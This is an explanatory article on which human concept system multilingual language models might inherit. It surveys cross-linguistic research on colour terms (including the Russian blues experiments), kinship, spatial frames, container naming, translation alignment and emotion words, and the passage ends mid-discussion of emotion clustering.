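# Which human concept system language models inherit from multilingual and multicultural text

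## Concepts, ontologies and what a language model could inherit

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text written by people who speak many different languages, and those people do not all sort the world into the same categories. An English speaker calls any male sibling a "brother". In Korean, a man's older brother is his *hyeong*, a woman's older brother is her *oppa*, and a younger brother of either is a *namdongsaeng*. The University of British Columbia tells learners of Korean that they cannot speak of a brother or sister without specifying whether that person is older or younger. Indiana University's *Korean Kinship Terms* shows that the terms depend on the speaker's sex only for older siblings. A model trained on both languages could end up with one category for brothers, three, or something in between.

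English speakers can still say "older brother", although English has no single word for it. Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues (2025), in *If you can distinguish, you can express*, treat it as a founding principle of linguistics that people who can tell two things apart can also put the difference into words. Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects*, use the term lexical gap for a concept like this, for which a language has no concise equivalent. Mismatches also arise when speakers use one word form for two concepts, which linguists call colexification. Koreans, for example, use *halmeoni* for both a grandmother and an old woman.

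A whole system of such categories is called an ontology. Computer scientists borrowed the word from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. In computing, according to Gruber's (2009) *Ontology (Definition)*, an ontology specifies the concepts, relationships and other distinctions that matter for modelling a domain. For example, an engineer building a family-tree database has to decide whether to use one category for brothers or separate categories for older and younger brothers. The looser sense relevant to language models is the set of categories a mind or model uses to sort the world, and the relations among them. Nobody writes down a language model's ontology, so researchers have to infer it.

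Gruber observed that an engineered system can accept and produce statements in the terms of an ontology without using those terms as its internal encoding. The same applies to language models, so a model might use *hyeong* and *oppa* correctly in Korean sentences and still classify siblings differently in its internal representations.

### Concept structure, cultural knowledge and values

People who ask whether a model "understands Korean culture" could mean at least three things. One is concept structure, which is where a concept's boundaries lie and which other concepts it is close to. Another is cultural knowledge, or facts that differ by place or community. A third is values, or what a person or community considers good, right or important, which researchers often measure with surveys.

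Who counts as a *hyeong* is a matter of structure. Whether tofu pudding comes sweet or salty is a matter of knowledge: Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, note that in China it is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north, and diners from both ends of the country can share the concept of tofu pudding perfectly well. Whether a man ought to defer to his *hyeong* is a question of values, and two Koreans who agree on who the *hyeong* is may disagree about that. (Liu and colleagues separate values from norms and morals, the rules that govern behaviour. The broader sense of "values" takes in both.)

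Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) make similar distinctions in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*. One of their examples of a structural mismatch is the Danish word *kop*, which an English translator has to render as either "cup" or "mug". The translator may have to see the object to choose, and knowing facts about Denmark would not help.

The theory of concepts gives some support for separating structure from knowledge. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, uses "concept" for the mental representation that refers to a kind of thing, and "conceptions" for the information a thinker stores about it. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a mistaken conception, but her word still refers to the disease her doctor is talking about. Shea's distinction doesn't exactly match the one between structure and knowledge, because he also counts prototypes (the typical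 features people use when they categorise) as conceptions, and prototypes surely affect where people draw a boundary in practice. Some differences could also be classed as either structure or knowledge. Liu and colleagues class as knowledge the fact that a rapidly rotating tropical storm is likely a "hurricane" off the United States and a "typhoon" off Korea, but the two words could as easily be treated as names for separate categories that divide storms by ocean.

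The distinction still matters because a result about a model's word meanings, cultural knowledge or values is weak evidence about the other two. Khalilia and colleagues used Google Translate to translate "my sister is ten years older than me" into Javanese. The output used *adhi*, a word for younger siblings only, so it meant "my younger sibling is ten years older than me". A system could hold every fact in an encyclopedia of Java and still make this mistake. Conversely, a model could get all its sibling terms right and fail a quiz on Javanese festivals, or answer a survey about family duty the way a typical American would.

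Languages and cultures do not match one to one, which also complicates the question of whose concepts a model inherits. Hershcovich and colleagues call it unjustified to assume that English carries a single set of worldviews, interests and norms. They cite the Nordic countries, where a fairly homogeneous culture spans several languages. "The English ontology" is therefore shorthand for the categories that English words make easy to name, which English speakers in Lagos and Leeds may use somewhat differently.

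### How a model comes to have categories

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model learns to predict the next one without ever receiving a list of categories. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes how the model makes a prediction. Each token becomes an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a series of layers, and the model then computes a probability for every token that could come next.

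Each layer takes in one list of numbers per position in the text and puts out another of the same length. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state, and it represents the text at that position. The initial embedding of "brother" reflects the word itself. In later layers, the hidden state also reflects the words before it, so "brother" can have noticeably different hidden states in a sentence about a monastery and a sentence about a family.

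*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the last step as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

P(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here *h* is the final hidden state, *W* and *b* are learned numbers used to score every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The less probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the training text, the larger its error. Training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce that error.

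Language models pick up categories because they help with prediction. When a Korean woman writes about her older brother, the word *oppa* is likely to follow, and a model that tracks her sex and his age will predict it better than one that does not. Tracking either helps much less with English text, since "brother" fits in every case. The general idea is the distributional hypothesis, that the words around a word can pick out its meaning, which Shea describes as the basic principle at work in large language models. It is also why researchers use closeness between embeddings or hidden states to measure concept structure, though the measure is imperfect because two texts can also resemble each other in topic or style.

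*Large Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns from a large text collection by repeatedly predicting text, and post-training as the later stage that changes the model to help it follow instructions and human preferences. The model gets most of its exposure to different languages during pretraining. Post-training may change which answers the model tends to give but leave its categories largely the same, or it may change both. These possibilities are hard to distinguish by testing only the finished model.

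The middle layers of a multilingual model form a shared semantic space if texts of similar meaning get similar hidden states there, whatever their language. The logit lens applies the formula above to a middle-layer hidden state, as if it came from the last layer, to see which word it is closest to. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with one from another run and observes how the output changes. This tests what causes the output, not just which hidden states resemble each other. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states to push the output towards some property. Cross-lingual alignment is training or steering that brings a model's representations of different languages closer together.

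### Five candidate answers

A model's ontology matters if anyone wants to state a system's goal in terms of concepts it has learned. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* treats even the goal of making diamond as hard to specify for a machine. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are about things in people's models of the world. If those models differ between communities, a goal that uses the machine's version of a concept may fit one community's values but not another's.

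The model may inherit the English ontology and translate other languages into and out of it. The middle layers would then represent the Korean word *hyeong* (a male speaker's older brother) as "brother", and the information about age and the speaker's sex would return only near the output, if at all. Finding English words with the logit lens would suggest this but not establish it, since a hidden state might lie nearest to an English word simply because English words are so common in the training text. Better evidence would be that the model applies English distinctions to languages that don't make them and loses distinctions that those languages do make. Indonesian, for instance, uses *kakak* and *adik* for older and younger siblings of either sex. A model with the English ontology should represent Indonesian siblings mainly as brothers and sisters, and only weakly as older and younger.

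A weighted average would instead put each of the model's boundaries between those of the communities whose text it was trained on, closer to those of the communities that wrote more of it. This idea suits cups and mugs better than brothers, because drinking vessels vary by degrees in height and thickness, while there is no halfway point between having one word for brothers and having three. Distances between concepts can still be averaged, so *hyeong* and *namdongsaeng* might be closer together in the model than they are for Korean speakers, yet further apart than in a purely English system. Evidence for this answer would be boundaries that match no actual community's and that shift gradually when researchers retrain the model on a different mixture of text.

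If the majority's ontology wins, the model adopts whichever division of each concept has the most text behind it. As the language mixture changes, a boundary should stay in place until another division has the most text, then jump. Where English supplies more than half of the relevant text and English writers agree among themselves, this predicts the same boundaries as the English ontology. To distinguish the two hypotheses, researchers need concepts that English divides differently from the other languages, and for which those languages together supply more text. Majorities also form within languages. Khalilia and colleagues report that Algerian Arabic has a word for a younger brother, *maazoozi*, with no equivalent in Gulf Arabic. A model that took its Arabic categories from whichever dialect is most plentiful online could lose that word's concept, and a test that treats Arabic as one language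 would not detect the loss.

The model might also hold several ontologies and let context select among them. When prompted in Korean, it would draw category boundaries where Korean speakers do, and likewise for English. Correct word choice alone would not establish this because, as Gruber's remark suggests, the model could use the same categories throughout and only choose the right words at the end. The hidden states for the same sibling would also need to have different neighbours in the two languages, and patching in the Korean state would have to change the model's later inferences. A harder test is whether anything besides the prompt's language can select the ontology. An English question about a family in Seoul should activate the Korean categories if the model selects by culture, but not if it selects only by language.

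The remaining candidate is a common core of concepts with local differences at the edges. Khalilia and colleagues work with the Universal Knowledge Core, a human-built database with this structure. Its upper layer contains concepts that connect languages, and below it each language has its own lexicon of words, gaps, and any concepts found only in that language. They argue that this arrangement can represent worldviews that would be hard or impossible to reconcile in one global graph. A language model with a similar structure would show close agreement between languages on some concepts and much less on others. Patching a core concept from a Korean run into an English one should preserve its meaning, while patching *oppa* should lose some of it.

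This last answer is probably the easiest to believe and the hardest to disprove. Almost any results will show some agreement and some disagreement between languages, and researchers can always call whatever agrees the core. The answer becomes a testable prediction only if they specify the core concepts beforehand, for example by measuring how far human speakers of different languages agree, and then check whether the model's concepts differ between languages where the speakers' do.

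## How languages divide colour, kinship, space and everyday objects

Researchers need to know how people's concepts differ between languages before they can check whether a model's concepts differ in the same way. The cleanest comparisons show everyone the same things, such as paint chips, a family tree, toys on a table or a shelf of jars. If speakers of two languages then group the things differently by name, the reason can't be that they saw different things. It is much harder to find out whether they also think of the things differently.

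### Colour

A basic colour term is roughly a common word that covers a range of colours by itself, such as "blue" but not "navy". In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages draw between two and eleven basic categories from a common stock, and acquire them in a partly fixed order. Languages with two terms separate dark colours from light ones, languages with three add red, and terms for brown, pink or grey come late. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) calls Berlin and Kay's position the universalist view, and contrasts it with the relativist view that languages divide the colour continuum arbitrarily. Berlin and Kay allowed that Russian might have twelve basic terms, with *sinij* for dark blue and *goluboj* for light blue. Researchers have since found two basic blues in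 several other languages, including Greek, Turkish and Japanese.

In the World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrialised societies, named each of 330 colour chips. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) turns each language's answers into a naming distribution, q(w|c), the share of speakers who used the word *w* for the chip *c*. If 15 of 20 speakers use the same word for a chip, that word's share is 0.75. This distribution preserves the disagreement near the edges of a category, which a map with sharp borders would hide.

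The 2018 paper's hypothesis is that languages compress colours into words efficiently. A speaker sees a particular shade, but the listener gets only a word and has to guess the shade from it. In the standard notation for the Information Bottleneck, the best vocabulary minimises:

I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

*M* is the speaker's mental representation of the colour, *W* is the word, and *U* is the colour the listener is trying to recover. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits one variable gives about another. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds. The first term measures the vocabulary's complexity and the second its accuracy. β sets how many bits of complexity one more bit of accuracy is worth.

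Suppose there are eight equally common shades. One word for all of them has no complexity and gives the listener no information about the shade. Two words that cover four shades each have a complexity of one bit, and eight words have a complexity of three bits. Accuracy can never exceed complexity, so if β is 1 or less, a single word is as good as any other vocabulary. As β rises, the best vocabulary splits the shades into more categories. Because people perceive colours somewhat imprecisely, a word for four neighbouring shades is more informative than a word for four scattered ones with the same complexity.

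On this account, universalists and relativists are each partly right. The same kinds of category recur because all languages face the same trade-off and their speakers have similar eyes. But languages can strike the trade-off at different points, and no single point is correct. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) simulated how such vocabularies might arise. Their neural networks learned colour names from earlier networks and also used the names to communicate, and they converged on efficient systems similar to human ones. Learning alone or communication alone did not produce this result as clearly.

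The midpoint between two efficient vocabularies need not be efficient. If a language model holds a weighted average of human ontologies, its colour boundaries could therefore be worse for communicating than those of either original vocabulary.

### Kinship

Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, apply similar reasoning to words for relatives. They propose that good systems of categories are simple and let people communicate informatively. They calculated that the kinship systems in the world's languages achieve a near-optimal trade-off between simplicity and informativeness.

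A small family tree illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a person's mother and father each have one brother and one sister. English has four words for these six relatives. So do languages with the pattern that anthropologists call Iroquois, which use one word for a father and his brother and another for a mother and her sister.

| Relative | English | Iroquois pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | mother | first term |
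| Mother's sister | aunt | first term |
| Father | father | second term |
| Father's brother | uncle | second term |
| Father's sister | aunt | third term |
| Mother's brother | uncle | fourth term |

If people mention all six relatives equally often, the English and Iroquois systems are equally informative. In each, two words pick out one person and two words leave a choice between two people, so a listener lacks two-thirds of a bit of information on average. If each parent instead accounts for 30% of mentions and each aunt or uncle for 10%, the listener lacks 0.4 bits with the English system and about 0.65 with the Iroquois pattern. English is more informative at those frequencies, but the frequencies depend on how people live. Where a mother's sister does much of what a mother does, people may seldom need to distinguish the two.

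Simplicity can be measured by how short the definitions of the terms are. "A parent's brother" is short, and so is "father or father's brother". A language could instead use one word for the mother and the father's brother, and another for the father and the mother's sister. With the same percentages, that system would be exactly as informative as the Iroquois pattern, but its definitions would be more awkward. A single word for all six relatives would be very easy to learn, but if all six came up equally often, it would leave a listener with about 2.6 bits of uncertainty about which one was meant. Using six words would remove that uncertainty but require six definitions. Bower, reporting on the study for *Science News*, writes that some languages favour simplicity and others convey more information.

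In a commentary on Kemp and Regier's paper, Levinson (2012) objects that social functions and common descent also shape kinship systems. Fifty related languages may have inherited the same system from a single ancestor, so counting them as fifty independent cases could greatly overstate the statistical evidence. Social functions also complicate the explanation, because a community that treats the mother's brother's children as possible spouses, but not the mother's sister's, has a reason to distinguish these cousins that has little to do with efficient communication in general.

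Still, the efficiency account has held up well enough that researchers keep extending it. *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (2025), which uses kinship as its case study, points to similar patterns in colour and in object naming generally, and suggests that the pressures behind them are not specific to any one domain. If so, efficiency rules out many possible ontologies but still allows many others. A language model, however capable, couldn't work out from efficiency alone whether a father's brother is a kind of father, and would have to learn that from a community's text.

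### Space

Languages also differ in how people say where things are. *Space exploration* (Bohnemeyer, 2011), a set of lecture slides, gives three descriptions of a man standing near a tree. Saying he is at the side of the tree is intrinsic, because it relies on the parts of the tree itself. Saying he is to the right of the tree is relative, because it depends on where the observer stands. Saying he is east of the tree is absolute. An observer who walks round to the far side of the tree has to change "right" to "left" but can still say "east".

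English speakers mostly use left and right to describe where things are on a table. Speakers of some other languages use absolute directions even at this scale. The best-known are speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, who describe small objects as uphill or downhill of each other.

Psychologists have used a task that requires no speech to test whether this affects thought. A participant facing west memorises a row of toy animals that point to the right, which is also north. The participant then turns round to a second table and is asked to "make it the same" there. Right is now south, so the participant can preserve the animals' direction relative to the body or relative to the world, but not both. Speakers of languages like Dutch tend to keep the animals pointing right, while speakers of languages like Tzeltal tend to keep them pointing north.

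Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, doubted that language was the cause. They got English-speaking American students to respond either way by changing the landmarks around them. They suggested that people who live among stable landmarks may find it convenient to think in terms of them, and that their language reflects this. Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, replied that the most plausible interpretation of their cross-cultural data was still that different languages induce different ways of coding space. They also accused Li and Gleitman of conflating two frames of reference. A student who lines up the toys with a nearby landmark may be treating the landmark as part of the arrangement, which is intrinsic coding and requires no sense of north.

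The two sides returned to the dispute in 2011. Haun and colleagues reported that Dutch and Namibian children did worse when told to use the frame that their language did not favour, which suggests a difference in competence as well as in preference. Li, Gleitman and their collaborators found that Tzeltal speakers could reason well in terms of their own bodies when a task had one right answer. Bohnemeyer and Levinson say that the two papers were partly at cross-purposes, which seems right, although Levinson is not a neutral observer. Open-ended tasks show what people do by habit, while tasks with one right answer show what they can do. The results are compatible if most people can use both frames but use one far more fluently. None of these experiments can fully separate the effects of language from those of the rest of a way of life, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow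 up speaking a particular language.

The efficiency account also covers some spatial words. *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought* (2019) describes how Khetarpal and colleagues used the same principles of communication to explain both the universals and the variation in how languages categorise spatial relations.

### Everyday objects

Nature constrains how people group chairs and jars less than how they group colours, so languages vary more in how they name these objects. English distinguishes a chair, which seats one person, from a sofa, which seats several. Chinese speakers instead use *yizi* for hard seating and a different word for upholstered seating, so they group a padded armchair with sofas.

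In 1999, Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues showed sixty ordinary containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese and asked them to name each one. The three groups divided the objects by name quite differently. Chinese speakers, for example, used one name for many objects that English speakers divided among bottles, jars and containers. But the groups agreed closely when they sorted the same objects by similarity.

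Languages group everyday objects under different names partly because names depend on history as well as resemblance. English speakers may call a plastic shampoo container a bottle, whatever its shape, because its glass predecessors were bottles. Speakers of a language in which the earlier containers had a different name would extend that name instead.

Sorting may be too coarse a measure, because people who sort by overall similarity may rely on what they can see. They could then agree about shape and material while expecting different things of a "jar" and a *frasco*. The study still shows that names alone are a poor guide to which things people regard as alike.

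Speakers of the three languages in Malt's container study drew the boundaries between names differently but mostly agreed on which containers were similar. Testing a model's names for containers and testing the distances between its hidden states could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it has a single ontology, and both could be right. People can see and handle a jar whatever language they speak, which may keep their similarity judgements close together. A model trained only on text learns about jars through the words for them, so its similarities could follow its names more closely than a person's do.

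### The Russian blues

Linguistic relativity, also called the Sapir–Whorf or Whorfian hypothesis, is the idea that the language people speak affects how they think or perceive. According to its strong form, people can scarcely think what their language doesn't express. According to weaker forms, language affects attention, memory or how quickly people make a judgement. Researchers usually test the idea by studying colour.

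Early experiments asked people to remember colours or to judge which ones looked most alike. The psychologist Steven Pinker found the results unsurprising, because someone who sees three similar chips and doesn't know what the experimenter wants might well pair the two that share a name. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed a task to avoid this problem.

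They recruited 26 native Russian speakers and 24 native English speakers in the Boston area. In each trial, the participant saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched the upper one exactly. The wrong square was two or four steps away on a scale of twenty blues. All three squares stayed on the screen and the question had a correct answer, so participants had little to remember and no need to guess what the experimenter wanted. Afterwards, the Russian speakers sorted the blues into *sinij* and *goluboj*, and the English speakers sorted them into dark and light blue, which showed where each person drew the boundary between the two categories.

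Participants did the task once by itself, once while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and once while remembering a pattern of shaded squares. Rehearsing digits interferes with using language, while remembering the pattern is about as hard but does not. The table gives the category advantage for blues two steps apart, which is how many milliseconds faster people were when the two colours lay on opposite sides of their boundary than when both lay on the same side.

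| Second task | Russian speakers | English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 14 |
| Remembering a pattern | 109 | 11 |
| Rehearsing digits | −64 | 3 |

The 124-millisecond advantage was about a tenth of Russian speakers' response time. The reversal to −64 milliseconds under digit rehearsal could be due to chance (p = 0.076), but the difference between the two figures was statistically significant. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition, and neither group showed one for blues four steps apart.

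When asked to divide blues into dark and light, English speakers put the boundary in almost the same place as Russian speakers did. English speakers can therefore make the distinction, just as they can say "older brother". Winawer and colleagues suggest that Russian speakers differ in making it habitually, because they have to choose between *sinij* and *goluboj* in ordinary speech. Since rehearsing digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage, they also argue that language acts during the decision and has not permanently changed how people see colour. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* points out that the words could come to mind spontaneously and affect the judgement, even if participants don't name the colours on purpose.

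The accuracy data complicate the reaction-time result. With no second task, Russian speakers were faster across the boundary for similar blues but also less accurate, at 87% against 93%. Winawer and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that participants had not simply traded accuracy for speed.

### Attempts to replicate

The 2020 experiments by Martinovic and colleagues used the same tasks and mostly failed to find the effect. In the first experiment, 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls at the University of Aberdeen saw fifteen of the original twenty blues. Each person compared each pair of colours 40 times, compared with four times in Winawer's study. Crossing the boundary made no reliable difference to either group's speed. When the researchers assigned everyone the same boundary and kept very slow responses in the data, they found a cross-boundary advantage among Russian speakers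 but also across the whole sample, which would not be expected if the effect were specific to Russian speakers.

Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original effect came from darkness. People take longer to tell dark blues apart, and the delay is larger in a slower group. Winawer's Russian speakers averaged 1,085 milliseconds, against 938 for English speakers. Since some of the pairs within a category were very dark, averaging over all of them could make pairs that crossed the boundary look fast. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why rehearsing digits would remove the advantage. Participants saw the same blues in every condition and were even slower while rehearsing, so an effect of darkness should have persisted or grown. The first experiment had no second task, such as rehearsing digits, so it could not test this.

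Its samples were also imperfect. Most of the Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states, and seven of the controls were not native English speakers. The second experiment, in Moscow, used people who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. They were faster across the boundary between *goluboj* and green, but not across the one between *sinij* and *goluboj*. This is stronger evidence against the original claim, because the task evidently could detect a boundary effect in these people. The boundary between the two blues also moved when the researchers showed more light or more dark examples. However, Russian speakers in Aberdeen switched from one name to the other more sharply than the controls did, so the two blues seem to be more definite categories for them.

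The best-known evidence that language affects an early stage of colour perception in the brain is now doubtful. Thierry and colleagues had reported that the brains of Greek speakers, who also have two basic words for blue, reacted more strongly to an unexpected change between light and dark blue than to one between light and dark green. The reaction came about a fifth of a second after the colour appeared, which seemed too early for deliberate naming. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, repeated the procedure with 27 Russian speakers and found no reliable difference between blues and greens. The data were about three times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. Two further experiments traced the brain signal to contrast, mainly in brightness. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained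 deep neural network*, published a few months earlier, had simulated English and Russian speakers with artificial neural networks and found that they responded differently to blue. The simulation shows only that language could have such an effect on a brain-like system.

The 2026 study measured brain responses to colours that participants could ignore, so it does not show whether words matter when people have to compare colours. Its authors think the task probably determines whether colour categories have an effect. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) cites recent findings that category effects vary with attention, task demands and experience. The size of the colour difference also seems to matter. According to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, earlier studies found no category effect for differences that people could barely see, but many found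 one for larger differences.

### Whether different words mean different concepts

Research on colour gives some support to both universalism and relativism. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* lists three colour distinctions that are close to universal: black against white, warm against cool, and red. People whose language has one word for blue and green can still see the difference between them. In support of relativism, the same review describes an experiment in which Kay and Kempton found that English speakers exaggerate the difference between green and blue compared with speakers of Tarahumara, a Mexican language. Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), who are critics of strong relativity, observe in *Relations between language and thought* that most modern commentators fall somewhere between the universalist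 and relativist extremes.

*The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* offers a precise version of the middle position. In its model, a person recalling a colour combines an imperfect memory of the shade with the category it belonged to. If the memory is vague but the person knows the colour was "green", the best guess moves towards a typical green. People should therefore be better at telling remembered colours apart when a category boundary in their language separates them. Experiments have found this for English speakers at the boundary between green and blue, and for speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, at the different boundaries of their own language. Words matter most in this model when other information is poor, which would explain why their effects are easier to find when people remember colours than when the colours are in plain view.

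The middle position fits the other domains fairly well too. People can usually draw distinctions that their language doesn't require, and they often agree on which things are alike. Their language affects which distinctions they habitually make and may affect their answers when they are unsure. Communities do differ in concept structure, then, but much less than their vocabularies would suggest.

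Bilingual people are probably the closest human counterpart to a multilingual model. Tatar has six basic colour terms and Russian has twelve, and people in Tatarstan who speak both keep the two systems distinct. But bilingual speakers' colour categories also show some blending between their languages. One person can evidently do both, so evidence that a model switches between ontologies would not rule out some averaging.

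## How closely translated words match in meaning

Colour chips and jars allow clean comparisons, but they cover very little of any vocabulary, and words like "love" and "Tuesday" have no physical examples to show people. To compare languages more broadly, researchers use text to check whether a word and its dictionary translation have the same neighbours in meaning. They call the degree of match semantic alignment. Like language models, this approach relies on the distributional hypothesis.

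### Measuring alignment

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) measured how closely words for 1,010 everyday concepts align in meaning across 41 languages. The words came from NorthEuraLex, a database that draws on dictionaries. Each language had its own embeddings, trained only on that language's Wikipedia, so text in one language did not influence the embeddings for another.

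To compare "beautiful" with the French *beau*, the procedure first finds the hundred nearest neighbours of "beautiful" among the English words on the list. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when both point the same way. "Colourful" scores 0.55, "love" 0.53 and "delicate" 0.51. The next step is to translate each neighbour into French and calculate its similarity to *beau*. *Multicolore* scores 0.22, *aimer* 0.32 and *fin* 0.20. Alignment in this direction is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

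a(English → French) = r(sᵢ, s′ᵢ), for neighbours i = 1 to 100

Here sᵢ is the similarity of neighbour *i* to "beautiful", s′ᵢ is the similarity of its translation to *beau*, and r is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of similarities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If every similarity were lower in French by the same amount, the correlation would not change. But "colourful" drops by 0.33 while "girl" and "rich" hardly drop, which changes the order and reduces the correlation.

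The procedure is then repeated in the opposite direction, and the concept's score is the average of the two results. The nearest neighbours of *beau* include the French words for brother, father, son and uncle, whose English translations are much further from "beautiful". This is probably because *beau-frère* means brother-in-law and *beau-père* means father-in-law. Some of the misalignment therefore probably reflects how French forms compound words and has little to do with the concept of beauty.

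### Which words align

Even two samples of the same language don't match perfectly. When Thompson and colleagues compared English embeddings from two different collections of text, the average alignment was 0.53, ranging from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty". Scores between languages have to be interpreted against that benchmark.

| Word or group | Alignment between languages |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
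| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather | 0.12 |
| Branch | 0.12 |

The concepts fall into 21 domains. Quantity, time and kinship have the highest average alignment, while the house, basic actions and motion have the lowest. Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores to the domains' internal structure. If two communities use a twelve-month calendar, "March" has much the same relation to "April" in both languages, whereas no comparable system relates a feather to a branch. Alignment also reflects small irregularities in a system. Irregular Danish numerals, such as *halvfjerds* (seventy, originally "three and a half twenties"), align slightly less well with other languages' numerals than regular Danish numerals do.

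Kinship's place near the top seems odd, given how differently Korean and English speakers classify siblings. Alignment probably depends on a word's neighbours and hardly at all on exactly what the word covers. *Oppa* and "brother" could both be close to the words for mother, sister and uncle, and would then align well even though *oppa* is the narrower term. Two words with a high score therefore have similar positions among other concepts, but may still cover different things.

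Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, looked for a connection between the two. They used a database of 37,370 gaps in the kinship vocabularies of 699 languages, and checked whether languages with similar gaps also had better-aligned kinship words. They report that versions of the measure based on a model's hidden states correlated substantially with shared gaps, while those based on one fixed embedding per word, as in Thompson's study, did not. (Their discussion is more cautious, and describes only a slight preference for hidden states.)

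Different versions of the measure ranked domains very similarly across 16 languages, with correlations of up to 0.93, but their scores for individual words correlated at only about 0.5. Results about domains are therefore more reliable than results about any particular word. Inspecting a word's neighbours can still be informative. For example, "pig" aligns less well between English and Arabic than between English and German. Its neighbours in English and German include foods such as butter and salt, while in Arabic they are all animals, perhaps because Islam forbids pork.

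### Comparison with human judgements

Thompson and colleagues checked their alignment scores against people's ratings of how similar translated words are. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs, which means the scores account for about a ninth of the variation in those ratings, and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. Averaging the Dutch–English pairs within each domain raised the correlation to 0.60, which again suggests that the measure is noisy for single words and better for groups.

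Another check compared how consistently speakers of different languages name the same picture. In one naming study, every Spanish speaker called a clothes hanger a *percha*, while 77% of English speakers said "hanger" and only 33% of Italians used the most common Italian word. Concepts with larger differences in naming agreement between languages tended to have lower alignment.

Thompson and colleagues call their estimate of how much meanings differ conservative, because text omits what people learn from direct experience, such as living with dogs, and any further differences in that knowledge would make meanings less aligned than the text indicates. They could be right, but Malt's study of containers suggests that text alone exaggerates the differences.

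How closely translated words appear to match also depends a good deal on what they are compared with. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, compared 53 languages using the same database of concepts. When they described each word by its similarity to its hundred nearest neighbours, the average agreement between languages was 0.33 on a slightly stretched correlation scale, and using the whole vocabulary raised it to 0.42. When they instead measured how closely each word related to 13 broad dimensions, such as colour, smell, number and emotion, agreement rose to 0.63. Random sets of 13 dimensions rarely did as well, so the increase isn't just from using fewer numbers. Languages evidently agree more on whether a rose has to do with smell than on which other words are closest to "rose", so no single percentage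 can express how much meaning they share.

### Culture, history and geography

Thompson and colleagues found that misalignment follows a pattern among languages, so it is not only noise. Words aligned better between languages that were geographically closer, had more similar cultures, or, within the Indo-European family, were more closely related. The researchers measured cultural similarity by 92 nonlinguistic traits, including how communities obtain food and whom people marry. Together, the three factors accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment between languages. Cultural similarity still predicted alignment after the researchers controlled for geography and descent.

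The connection with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body. It was weak and statistically unreliable for words about emotion, cognition, motion and basic actions. The result for emotion may be weak because the study used the wrong cultural traits, since knowing whether a community herds or farms tells a researcher more about its words for animals than about its words for emotions.

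Fu and colleagues found that climate also explained differences in word meaning beyond those associated with geographic, linguistic and cultural distance, both in the embeddings and in ratings by speakers of eight languages. All these findings are correlations. Neighbouring communities share trade, ancestry, weather and religion, and statistical controls can only partly separate these factors.

### Emotion words

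In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) compared emotion concepts in 2,474 languages using colexification, the use of one word for two or more concepts. Languages often colexify concepts because speakers regard them as similar. Persian speakers use *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while speakers of one dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, use *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as more like regret, and speakers of the Dargwa dialect may think of it as more like anxiety.

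The researchers built a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families. A link between two concepts is stronger when more languages in the family have one word for both. The researchers then used an algorithm to sort each network into clusters of closely linked concepts and compared the clusters between families with the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 when two families have identical clusters and 0 when their clusters match only as much as expected by chance.

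Suppose one family groups fear with anxiety and grief with regret, while another leaves fear by itself and groups anxiety, grief and regret together. Only anxiety has moved, and the families still agree about three of the six possible pairs, because both group grief with regret and keep fear separate from those two. However, that much agreement is expected by chance for clusters of these sizes, so the index is exactly 0. With 24 concepts, moving one lowers the index less, but a low value still doesn't mean that two families have nothing in common.

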